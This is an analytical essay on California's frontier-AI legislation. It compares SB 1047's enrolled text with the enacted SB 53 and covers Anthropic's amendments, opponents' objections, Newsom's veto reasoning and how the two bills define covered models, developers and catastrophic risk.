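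Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argued that liability works better than regulation when companies understand their risks better than the government does, and worse when they couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Anthropic's argument relies on the first condition, which seems to hold for frontier AI. But catastrophes make the other two problems more likely. A startup that has spent its $200 million on one model can't pay for $5 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent a $5 billion disaster than a $200 million one.

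Anthropic also presented it as an advantage that developers who honestly doubted a risk could decline to guard against it "at their own peril", though other people would be at risk too.

The company had an interest in the proposal, since it already had a protocol and would have had to do little more. But the proposal would have exposed it to liability after a disaster, which suggests that weakening the bill was not its only aim.

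### What lawmakers accepted and what remained

| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the enrolled text did |
|---|---|
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Made it one of four factors |
| Sharply limit enforcement before harm | Limited the largest penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, but kept injunctions |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it and moved some of its work to the Government Operations Agency |
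| Let the agency only raise the compute threshold | Let the agency raise or lower it |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed them |
| Stop requiring detailed test plans before training | Required a testing procedure before training and records of specific tests before release |
| Drop the rules on uniform pricing | Dropped them |
| Drop customer checks at large computing clusters | Kept them |
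| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Kept the 72-hour deadline |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Kept it |

With perjury removed, the bill required developers to give the Attorney General "statements of compliance" instead of sworn certificates. Calvin wrote that the bill now created no new criminal liability, but that existing law on submitting false documents to public agencies would still apply. The Frontier Model Division was also removed, but the Government Operations Agency inherited the power to issue safety guidance and could write binding rules for auditors, whom the division could only have advised.

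On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway" between the company's own proposal and the original bill, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company wasn't certain (Anthropic, 2024). News reports counted Anthropic among the bill's supporters, but Amodei did not ask Newsom in the letter to sign it.

Amodei praised the requirement to publish protocols and be honest about them, and the link between a protocol's quality and liability. His remaining concerns were mostly about pre-harm enforcement under other names:

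From 2026, auditors would have checked compliance with every requirement, including the duties of reasonable care. Each year, before any harm occurred, they would have had to decide whether a company had been careful enough. The company would not have had to adopt their recommendations. As best Anthropic understood, the arrangement would not have led to unnecessary enforcement, but it still worried that the wording was ambiguous.

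The Attorney General could seek an injunction, a court order requiring a developer to stop or change what it was doing, over any violation, even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic considered this power much narrower than the enforcement in earlier drafts, but still "a vector for overreach".

The history of the injunction rule supports Anthropic's concern. In the spring drafts, a court could grant an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, while civil penalties had no such condition. The enrolled text reversed this, requiring harm or an imminent threat for penalties of up to 10 or 30 percent of a model's training cost and stating no condition for injunctions. Calvin replied that California courts already limit injunctions to wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the bar was "high but reachable when truly necessary". That limit would probably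 have prevented an injunction over a late report, but it would have left plenty of room to argue about a model that the Attorney General considered dangerous and its developer considered safe.

### One attack under two versions of the bill

Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing to train a model with 2×10^26 operations. It hires outside experts, who spend two months trying to get the model to help with cyberattacks, including after fine-tuning. They find nothing worrying, and the company releases the model. Eight months later, criminals connect it to other software in a way the experts never tried and use it to attack a water system, causing $700 million in damage.

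Under the March text, the company would probably have certified its model after testing, which would have excused it from most of the remaining duties. The case would then depend on whether its determination was "unreasonable". Under the bill's quite narrow definition, a determination was unreasonable if the developer had ignored a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its tests. A risk counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, a government body or certain independent organisations had identified it by the time of release.

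Under the enrolled text, the company would have had no certificate to rely on. It would have owed the full set of duties throughout, and a court would have considered the four factors in deciding whether it took reasonable care.

| What people knew at release | March text | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had thought of the method | The determination stands, so the company keeps its exemption | The company probably took reasonable care, but the Attorney General can argue that better tests would have found the method |
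| A rival had published the method a month earlier | If the company ignored it, the determination is unreasonable and the exemption gives no protection | The missed publication is strong evidence of carelessness, but not conclusive |
| The company's own staff had noticed it and managers ignored them | The company could not honestly have ruled out the danger | The company fails on the rigour of its investigation, and probably on following its protocol |

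The March text was better for the careful developer in the first row because its answer was fairly clear. It was harsher in the second row, where a company that lost the exemption would also have skipped the shutdown capability, the security measures and the other duties that the exemption had excused. Each omission could count as a violation.

The enrolled text would also have required the Attorney General to connect the violation to the attack before collecting the large penalty. If the company had skipped a test that would have found no problem, the omission would not have caused the attack. If it had skipped one that would have revealed the attack method, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been about $15 million, or 10 percent of the computing cost. Damages could have been far larger, up to the $700 million that the victims lost.

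Suppose a researcher publishes the method two months after release, six months before the attack. The March clause on foreseeability covered only what others had identified by the time of release, so the certificate would have remained valid, although the company still had to re-evaluate its safeguards periodically. Under the enrolled text, the company could not keep offering a model on its own servers once the model posed an unreasonable risk, so it would have had to fix the problem or withdraw the model. If it had published the weights, it could have stopped distributing them, but the criminals might already have had a copy.

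## Opposition after the August amendments and the governor's veto

The August amendments are a rough test of how much SB 1047's wording mattered to its opponents. Opponents who mainly disliked a vague or overbroad term should have softened their position once Wiener rewrote it, while those who objected to any state law of this kind would have kept opposing the bill.

Anthropic was the only major critic that clearly changed its position, and most of what it had asked for concerned enforcement, not definitions. Critics' positions are an imperfect test of the amendments, though. The amendments did not change the size threshold for covered models, so people who objected to it had no reason to change their minds. Opponents also had a tactical reason to hold out, since a group that declares itself satisfied gets no further concessions.

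### Positions before and after the amendments

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), an investment firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, sent Wiener a long letter of objections on 2 August. Lofgren (2024), a San Jose Democrat and the ranking member of the House science committee, sent him her own objections on 7 August. Wiener announced the amendments on 15 August, and the same day Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House urged Newsom to veto the bill.

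The later letters responded to the amended bill. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly on 19 August, and OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August. On 23 August, a business coalition circulated the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), which asked Assembly members to vote no.

| Opponent | Before the amendments | After them | Objections about definitions | Other objections |
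|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Would support the bill only if amended | Thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Few | Enforcement before harm |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Opposed | Size thresholds, derivatives, reasonable assurance, shutdown | Interstate commerce, perjury, liability, the economy |
| Chamber of Commerce coalition | Opposed | Opposed | Size test, critical harm, reasonable care | Liability, competitiveness, preference for federal rules |
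| House Democrats | Eight urged a veto | Lofgren and Eshoo still opposed | No settled standards or terms in the field | Weak evidence, open source, federal interest |
| OpenAI | In talks with Wiener's staff | Opposed | None | Federal role, national security, competitiveness |

The table omits Google and Meta because the press coverage contains little about their reasons for opposing the bill. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) names Google as an opponent, and the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* names Meta, but neither article explains what the company wanted changed.

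### What Andreessen Horowitz got right about the wording

Andreessen Horowitz made about ten separate arguments. Two were about definitions (the thresholds were arbitrary and the terms were vague), and a third, about the shutdown requirement, depended partly on the wording. These were its main complaints about the text:

| Complaint on 2 August | Was it right about the July text? | What August changed |
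|---|---|---|
| The bill covered fine-tuning whatever it cost | Yes, although 3×10^25 operations would have cost about $42 million | Added a $10 million minimum |
| Anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law | No, because small modifications left the duties with the original developer | Nothing |
| Nobody could tell what "reasonable assurance" meant, short of certainty | Partly, because the bill said only what the phrase did not mean | Replaced it with reasonable care |
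| Developers had to be able to shut down models outside their control | Yes, on a literal reading | Limited the duty to models they controlled |
| The thresholds would soon catch many startups | Doubtful, because of the cost test | Nothing |
| The definition of artificial intelligence could take in ordinary tools | It hardly mattered, because the safety duties began only with covered models | Nothing |

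The firm's evidence about startups was weak. It wrote that at least three existing models already exceeded the threshold of 3×10^25 operations, up from none 16 months earlier. But that threshold applied to the computing used to fine-tune a model that was already covered. The firm was counting the whole original training of Google's Gemini Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 and probably OpenAI's GPT-4, none of which was a covered model.

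It also pointed out that several of its startups had raised well over $100 million. The cost test counted only computing costs, so a startup could raise $300 million and still not be covered by the bill.

Another comparison was with the export controls of the 1990s, which restricted sales of "supercomputers" slower than a modern phone. This is a fair criticism of any threshold that relies on computing power alone, but SB 1047 also had a cost test, and fewer models trained with a given amount of computing power would have met it as prices fell.

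The firm's other objections in the letter would have applied however carefully Wiener defined a covered model. It argued that SB 1047 violated the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that stops states from burdening interstate trade far out of proportion to the local benefit. It called the benefit to California "essentially nil", partly because federal law already makes it a crime to build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. It also objected that the bill created new liability, because contracts between software companies and their customers usually rule out negligence claims for purely financial losses.

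The August amendments addressed several of the firm's complaints, including some of its best ones, but its position did not visibly change. After the veto, Roll Call reported, the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen thanked Newsom for choosing "freedom to compute" over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline".

### Objections to any bill of this kind

In a flyer sent to Assembly members on 23 August, the Chamber of Commerce coalition said that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill, but it also listed several things it wanted clarified.

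The coalition said the definition of critical harm was so broad that it included automated phishing campaigns, in which software sends fake messages to trick people into revealing passwords. Hardly any phishing campaign would have done enough damage to meet that definition.

The coalition's better question was whether releasing a model could ever meet the standard of reasonable care if the developer could not "totally eliminate" the chance that someone would use it to make a weapon. It could, because negligence law doesn't require zero risk. But neither the bill nor the case law established how much risk a company could accept when thousands of lives were at stake.

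The coalition compared AI developers under the bill to engine makers held "automatically liable" for whatever anyone built with their engines, but a developer that had taken reasonable care would not have violated the bill. The coalition's stronger example was someone fine-tuning a published model on weapons data that the original developer had deliberately left out. The bill would still have required the original developer to anticipate that before publishing, and supporters never claimed otherwise.

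The coalition kept complaining through every amendment since April that the bill equated size with risk, and Wiener never resolved the complaint. But the coalition had also opposed the spring drafts, which excused developers of demonstrably harmless models from most duties, so a definition based on capability probably would not have won its support.

Other business and policy groups were more direct. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, joined a letter to Newsom that acknowledged the amendments were made "in good faith" but said they could not fix the bill's fundamental problem, that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) reproduces the letter. SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), written by two more trade associations on 30 August, said the bill would undermine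 innovation, hurt California's economy and weaken national security.

OpenAI objected to the bill without disputing any of its definitions. It argued that federal agencies with the relevant expertise should handle weapons risks, that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in their competition with China, and that engineers would leave California. It accepted state legislation on deepfakes and bias in hiring. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill".

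That was a good debating point, but it doesn't refute OpenAI, since a company can think a law is well drafted and still think the wrong government is passing it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, gave a stronger reply in *Setting the Record Straight*. Gandhi reminded members of Congress who had made the same argument that they could override California at any time by passing a federal law.

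### What the members of Congress objected to

Lofgren's August letters show the difference between the two kinds of objection unusually well, because she wrote both before and after the amendments.

On 7 August she told Wiener that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". She wrote that no standard test could show with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm, and that the bill required companies to follow guidance that did not yet exist. She worried that developers would stop publishing open models if they were liable for misuse, and that nobody would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off. She also thought the bill neglected proven harms such as discrimination and deepfakes in favour of hypothetical ones.

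Her point about guidance was out of date, because the June amendments had already removed the duty to implement it. Wiener (2024) replied on 11 August, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, that NIST had published a detailed draft in July anyway. He wrote that legislators would never legislate if they waited for standards to become completely clear. On hypothetical harms, he listed nine other AI bills then before the legislature, several about deepfakes and election ads, and explained that California usually deals with such problems one bill at a time.

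Wiener's claim about shutdown was less well supported. He told Lofgren that developers had to be able to shut down only models in their own possession. He intended this, but the July text left it in doubt, as Andreessen Horowitz had noticed nine days earlier, and only the later amendments made his statement true.

The letter that Lofgren and seven colleagues sent to Newsom on 15 August repeated most of her arguments. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* quotes their complaint that it was "unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what end users do", though the bill had never required complete control. They wrote before they could account for that day's amendments, so the letter of 19 August is a better guide to what the changes achieved.

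In that letter, Lofgren and Eshoo credited Wiener and the Assembly with "additional flexibility and clarity" and called the new public reporting requirements a positive change. They supported the whistleblower protections and the public computing cluster. But they still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill", and their reasons had little to do with its wording:

- The tests and standards that the bill relied on were underdeveloped, so there was no evidence to justify such a restrictive law.
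- The best way to stop people making biological or chemical weapons was to control the physical tools they needed.
- A developer could publish a dangerous model in another state, and Californians could download it.
- The federal interest was strong enough for the state to step back.

The last argument was a considered one, since the two members had previously defended California's privacy and clean air laws against federal override. The argument about other states was weaker. Wiener had told Lofgren that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it trained its models, although Andreessen Horowitz found no such condition in the text. Under Wiener's reading, the bill would have covered a company like Meta but not a foreign laboratory with no customers in California.

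Lofgren and Eshoo raised one point about terms, writing that AI safety researchers disagreed about "scope, taxonomies, and definitions". SB 1047 tried to settle its own definitions, but it could not settle whether a test for dangerous abilities worked. They wanted better science before any law on the subject, so redrafting the bill would not have satisfied them.

The bill's sponsors and critics both sometimes misstated its definitions. Gandhi told the members of Congress that responsibility passed to anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model. He left out the compute threshold, which would have cost about four times as much to reach. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Roll Call that the bill made anyone who creates anything "responsible for the impacts on the whole chain of innovation". He ignored the cut-off for heavy fine-tuning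 and the standard of reasonable care, but his worry was sound, because the original developer did remain responsible for most modified copies.

### What Newsom's objections would have required

Newsom agreed with more of Wiener's case than many opponents did. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, that companies had to adopt safety protocols, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He thereby rejected the argument that OpenAI and Lofgren had pressed hardest. He objected mainly to how the bill chose what to regulate, so definitions are more prominent in the veto than in most of the earlier letters.

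Newsom asked whether the law should go by the cost and computing power behind a model or by its "actual risks". Going by actual risks would mean defining a covered model as one that can do certain dangerous things, which can only be found out by testing. The law would then have to make every developer test every model or use another rule, most obviously one based on computing power, to decide who has to test. Because a model's capabilities can't be tested before training, the duties to plan and to secure the model would also have to start later. Such a law would be better targeted than SB 1047 but harder to apply.

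Newsom also warned that "smaller, specialized models" might be as dangerous as the large ones or more so, which would leave the public with a "false sense of security". This criticism was fair, and a fairly simple remedy was to add a separate threshold for biological models, like the 10^23 operations in Biden's executive order, which developers could apply about as easily as the main one. But at the prices used earlier, 10^23 operations cost about $140,000, so a safety law with that threshold would have covered university laboratories and small biotechnology firms. That fits poorly with Newsom's concern, in the same sentence of his message, about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement".

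His next complaint was that the bill ignored whether people used a system in "high-risk environments", for critical decisions or with sensitive data. A law that met this objection would list uses instead of models, much as the EU's AI Act does for its high-risk category. Lawyers would find such a list easier to apply in many cases, since it is usually clear whether a system is being used in a hospital, for example. But the list would be poorly suited to critical harms, because someone planning a biological attack would probably ask a general chatbot for help at home, which would not normally count as a high-risk environment.

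Here is how three made-up systems would fare under each approach:

| System | SB 1047 | Test of dangerous capabilities | Size test with a lower biology threshold | List of high-risk uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general model above both size thresholds, answering customers' emails | Covered | Depends on the results | Covered | Not covered |
| A biology model trained with 10^24 operations for $1.4 million, used in research | Not covered | Covered if it could help make a weapon | Covered | Probably not covered |
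| A small model that helps run a power grid | Not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered | Covered |

A law that answered Newsom's objections about actual risks and specialised models would cover the biology model, while one that answered his objection about deployment would cover AI used in the power grid and exempt the customer service model. A legislature could do both, but it would need two definitions and probably two sets of duties.

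Newsom added that SB 1047 applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions", as long as a large system performed them. This was misleading because the bill's duties fell on the model's developer, and a shop that used the model to answer emails would have had none.

Mowshowitz replied that the bill didn't restrict functions and that a developer was "in the clear" once a model was safe to release. This was also an overstatement, because the developer still faced annual audits and could not keep offering a model that came to pose an unreasonable risk. His main and stronger argument was that a general model can be put to almost any use once it is public, and that a rule about uses gives the state no way to stop people who ignore it.

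Mowshowitz also warned that rules about uses would burden small companies more than SB 1047 would have. He cited the policy analyst Dean Ball, who pointed out that California already required companies seeking state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI. A startup that never trains a large model would have had no duties under SB 1047, but it could easily have a dozen uses to document.

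Newsom's last objection was that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Meeting it would have required a procedure more than a new definition. The bill already included part of that procedure, the Government Operations Agency's annual reset of the compute thresholds. Lawmakers could also have required a published analysis before the duties took effect and let the agency change the dollar threshold. This would have been the easiest of the changes that Newsom's message implied.

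Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". In Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), he also complained that Newsom found the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He had a point about the inconsistency, but the evidence favors Newsom, at least on the specific numbers, because the Assembly committee's own staff had been unsure whether models at 10^26 operations would be dangerous. Newsom's position is weaker in another respect, since the tests and records required by SB 1047 would have produced much of the evidence he wanted.

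### Were those his real reasons?

Many supporters did not believe Newsom's explanation. The journalist Kelsey Piper asked whether anyone in California thought he had really vetoed the bill because it wasn't comprehensive enough. Mowshowitz, who quotes her, argued that a lower size threshold would have made a veto more likely. He recalled that Newsom had worried about the bill's "chilling effect" only weeks earlier.

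The sceptics are probably right that Newsom would not have signed a broader bill. Almost every organised opponent wanted the bill to cover less, and it is hard to imagine him signing a version that also regulated university biology laboratories. But he may well have believed that the bill covered the wrong models, which is a different complaint from covering too few. Mowshowitz found one commentator, Ball, who took at least some of Newsom's words as sincere.

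Another argument against Newsom's sincerity was that he could have asked Wiener for changes while the legislature was still working on the bill, which Wiener said he would have welcomed. Newsom's silence is weak evidence, though, because he generally doesn't comment on pending legislation, according to Government Technology's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

Industry lobbying is the most common alternative explanation for the veto. Piper wrote that Newsom was "in the pocket of lobbyists", and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". Opponents did lobby hard, and they got the result they wanted. In September, Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that this was one of those bills where the outcome "depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were.

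That remark is good evidence that he was still open to persuasion a few weeks before the deadline, but it doesn't show who persuaded him. Supporters lobbied too. More than 4,000 people called his office in September asking him to sign, according to the bill's sponsors, and over 125 actors, directors and other entertainment figures signed a letter in support. Neither Piper nor Olle pointed to a particular meeting, donation or promise that changed his mind. Industry pressure probably contributed, but the claim that it was decisive rests mostly on the fact that he vetoed the bill.

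There is somewhat better evidence for the influence of Democrats in Congress. Their opposition was unusual and public, and because they belonged to the governor's own party, it made a veto politically easier for him. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi issued a statement the day after the letter from the eight members. The Chamber of Commerce coalition quoted her line that the bill was "well-intentioned but ill informed", and OpenAI cited both her and Lofgren.

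Newsom's reasoning also resembled that of the eight members. They had told him that other AI bills in Sacramento had a "firmer evidentiary basis", and he contrasted SB 1047 with the bills he had signed on "specific, known risks". He wrote that federal guidance would "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", a phrase Lofgren had used in her letter of 7 August. This might be a coincidence, or the phrase could have reached the governor's office through business groups, since CalChamber had reprinted it on 9 August. The similarities suggest that the letters shaped how Newsom explained the veto, but they don't show that the letters caused it, and he rejected Lofgren's view that the matter belonged to Congress.

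Mowshowitz also suggested that Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought it would help him become president, but offered no direct evidence. It was not obvious that a veto would help. A poll cited by the sponsors found that 77 percent of California voters supported the bill, though a candidate might care more about donors and business leaders than about voters' views on a bill few of them had read.

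The veto message suggests a simpler motive, which is concern for California's AI industry. Near the beginning, Newsom pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state. An estimate republished by Public Now put state income tax from the AI-related sector at about $1.86 billion in 2023. A governor could sincerely want AI regulation and still be unwilling to take risks with that industry, and Newsom had said at a technology conference that month that he wanted rules that supported "risk-taking, but not recklessness". This motive is enough to explain his reluctance, but not why he objected to the size test in particular.

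Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. SB 1047 had passed with 30 votes in the Senate but only 48 in the Assembly, six short of that threshold. MacKenzie reports in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a pro-regulation group, turned to Congress instead. It asked Pelosi and others who had sought the veto to pass national rules, starting with the parts of SB 1047 they had praised, such as whistleblower protection. Newsom announced that Fei-Fei Li and other academics would help California develop guardrails he could support.

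## How SB 53 rewrote the definitions

The academics whom Newsom had asked for help published their advice, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), on 17 June 2025. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, led the group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The report took no position on any bill, but it included a chapter on how a law should decide whom it covers. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, partly on that chapter.

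### What the working group recommended

The group compared four things that a threshold could measure:

| What the threshold measures | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, such as its staff or revenue | It can spare small companies the paperwork | It misses small companies with powerful models, and catches large companies in other industries that are only trying out AI |
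| The cost of building the model, such as training compute | A developer can estimate it before training | It predicts risk poorly and goes out of date |
| The model's results on tests of dangerous skills | It is close to what lawmakers worry about | Nobody knows the results until after training, and experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| The model's use, such as its number of customers | It is close to the harm that widespread use could do | Nobody knows it until after release, and the developer of an open model may never know |

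Bommasani and colleagues advised lawmakers to choose a measure that fits their aim. They thought general tests of company size were mostly undesirable, and noted that such tests might miss small developers such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. They said training compute should not be the only test, though it might work as a simple first filter to identify companies that deserve a closer look. They were even more skeptical of monetary tests because they found dollar amounts hard to compare between developers, which was an argument against SB 1047's $100 million test.

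The working group only partly supported Newsom, who had wanted a law based on actual risks. It agreed that tests of dangerous skills were promising but did not think they were ready to decide who had legal duties. Whatever measure lawmakers chose, they needed a way to replace it as well as change its numerical threshold. Two researchers had made a similar point in comments on the group's draft, warning that fixed numerical thresholds were particularly likely to become obsolete (Institute for Law & AI, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2025).

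The group favoured transparency for a more practical reason. AI companies know far more about their models than anyone else does, and they had not settled on what to publish. Much of the information already existed inside the companies, so publishing it would be little burden. In a mature industry, more openness might reduce innovation or expose trade secrets, but the group thought AI companies were still so far from good practice that they could be more open without giving up much of either.

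It also addressed the objection that disclosure can replace action. Its motto was "trust but verify", with verification to come from outside evaluators, protected whistleblowers and an incident reporting system.

### From a whistleblower bill to a disclosure law

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). By February it mainly proposed protections for whistleblowers at AI companies, and the Senate passed it 37–0 in the spring without any safety reporting requirements. In July, after receiving the working group's advice, he greatly expanded the bill. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), he summarized the change that mattered most to companies as "No liability."

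| Version | Who owed the main duties | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Anyone who had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | The Attorney General could redefine "large developer" from 2027 |
| 17 July | The same, if annual revenue exceeded $100 million | Yearly outside audits from 2030 |
| 2 September | The same, if annual revenue exceeded $500 million | |
| 5 September, then enacted | The same, with lighter duties for smaller developers | No audits, and only the Legislature can change the definitions |

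The $100 million revenue test came from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Its July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), quoted the working group's criticism of compute thresholds and offered the revenue test as a response. The test doesn't quite address the criticism, which was that compute indicates little about risk, because revenue indicates even less. The committee's better reason was that it did not want to burden startups. It took the figure from a proposal that Anthropic had published earlier that month.

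The September text removed the Attorney General's power to redefine "large developer", so the state could no longer update the definition without a new vote in both houses. Under the July text, the Attorney General could have replaced the compute test altogether, for instance with a test of capabilities. But he could not have extended the definition to poorly funded developers or developers well behind the leaders. If he found that they posed a substantial catastrophic risk, he could only send the Legislature a proposal.

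SB 53 went back to the committee on 11 September because it had changed so much on the Assembly floor, the chair explained in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Two witnesses from each side spoke for two minutes each. The Assembly passed the bill 59–7 the next day; SB 1047 had drawn 16 votes against it there. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists the Senate's final vote as 29–8. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

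### The two texts side by side

The right-hand column follows the enacted law as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), except for the penalty, which comes from the committee's September analysis.

| Question | SB 1047, enrolled text | SB 53, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | "Covered models": more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing | "Frontier models": general-purpose, with more than 10^26 operations, counting later modifications |
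| Which companies? | Every developer of a covered model | Every frontier developer for a few duties, and those with over $500 million in revenue for the rest |
| Which harms? | "Critical harms": mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage from some causes | "Catastrophic risk": more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage or loss, in one incident |
| Whose modified copies? | Usually the original developer's | No category |
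| What standard of conduct? | Reasonable care, and no release at an unreasonable risk | Publish and follow your own framework, and make no materially false statements |
| Who can change the compute threshold? | A state agency, with a board's approval | The Legislature |
| Largest penalty? | 10 percent of the training run's computing cost, or 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

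### Which models and which companies

SB 53 defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad set of data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The count includes fine-tuning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, and other material modifications, which settles a question SB 1047 left open. The company in the earlier example, which used 8×10^25 operations on a base model and 4×10^25 on reasoning training, now has a frontier model. The wording is less clear about distillation, because it doesn't expressly count the stronger model's computing towards the smaller model's total.

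Because SB 53 has no cost test, models trained with more than 10^26 operations stay covered even as training gets cheaper. More companies will therefore reach the threshold each year unless the Legislature raises it, though the revenue test exempts the smaller ones from most of the duties.

Four invented companies show the effect. Each covered training run under SB 1047 would have cost about $417 million at the prices used earlier:

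| Company | Under SB 1047 | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A search company with $50 billion in revenue trains a general model with 3×10^26 operations | Covered | All duties |
| A startup with $5 billion from investors and $80 million in revenue does the same | Covered | Light duties |
| A drug company with $20 billion in revenue trains a biology model with 3×10^26 operations | Covered | None |
| An AI company with $2 billion in revenue matches last year's best general model with 5×10^25 operations | Not covered | None |

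The revenue test in the second row doesn't count money from investors, so a company can raise enough to train one of the world's largest models and still not count as a large developer. The test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a startup that earned $80 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 would not take on a large developer's duties until January 2028.

Smaller frontier developers have only light duties. When they release a model, they must publish their website, a way to contact them, the release date, the model's supported languages and output types, its intended uses and any general restrictions on those uses. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but they don't have to assess that risk.

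### Where the derivatives went

SB 1047's drafters rewrote the rule on modified copies in June and again in August, and probably still got it wrong. SB 53 has no such rule. Instead, its definition of "frontier developer" covers only a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold.

Under SB 53, if a startup downloads an open-weight frontier model and spends $1 million fine-tuning it, the altered model is probably still a frontier model, because the original training counts toward the computing threshold. But the startup has no obligations under the bill, because it did too little of the training itself to be a frontier developer.

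The same wording can leave a model with no responsible developer. Suppose one company trains an open model with 8×10^25 operations, and an unconnected company adds 4×10^25. The total exceeds 10^26, but neither company has used that much, so on the most natural reading the result is a frontier model without a frontier developer. SB 1047 had a similar gap when several developers in a row each made small modifications to a model, and SB 53 still has a gap, though in a different place.

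The law is less clear about whether the original developer must consider what others do with its model. To "deploy" a model includes making it available for others to modify, and catastrophic risk includes foreseeable risks from deployment. A large developer that publishes its weights would therefore be wise to cover tampering in its risk assessments, but the law doesn't list tampering among the things a framework must discuss. Bommasani and colleagues had called the treatment of derivative models "essential" for keeping regulation proportionate, but only in a footnote, and they proposed no rule. Business groups asked for a sentence saying that a developer's obligations end when an unaffiliated party substantially modifies its model. The Legislature didn't include that sentence, or one saying that the obligations continue.

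### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk has two parts. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will materially contribute to harm on the required scale, and the harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
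- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition requires both the scale of harm and at least one of the three kinds of conduct, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents them as if any one were enough.

SB 53 resolved several puzzles in SB 1047's definitions. It replaced "mass casualties" with death or serious injury to more than 50 people (the July draft had said more than 100). It also counts property damage from weapons, as the Future of Life Institute had wanted in 2024, and drops the open-ended category of "other grave harms." The exclusion for public information now applies only if the information is available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a company can no longer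 claim it because a smaller chatbot would have given the same answer. The new wording also makes it easier to deal with the model that tutors a would-be poisoner for six months, since a library doesn't hold six months of personal corrections in anything like the same form.

The cyberattack clause became much narrower. The July draft covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, and SB 1047 had covered a model that gave precise instructions for one. SB 53 covers only a model that acts without meaningful human oversight. If a gang uses a model to find the flaws in a hospital network and write the code, but runs the attack itself, the attack doesn't count as a catastrophic risk, however much damage it does. This is odd, because the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the September analysis, explained the danger partly by a model's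 ability to write malicious code, which is just as useful in attacks that people supervise.

SB 53's test of "no meaningful human oversight" is also stricter than SB 1047's test of "limited" oversight. An agent that its owner checks once a day probably has limited oversight, but a court would have to decide whether it has no meaningful oversight.

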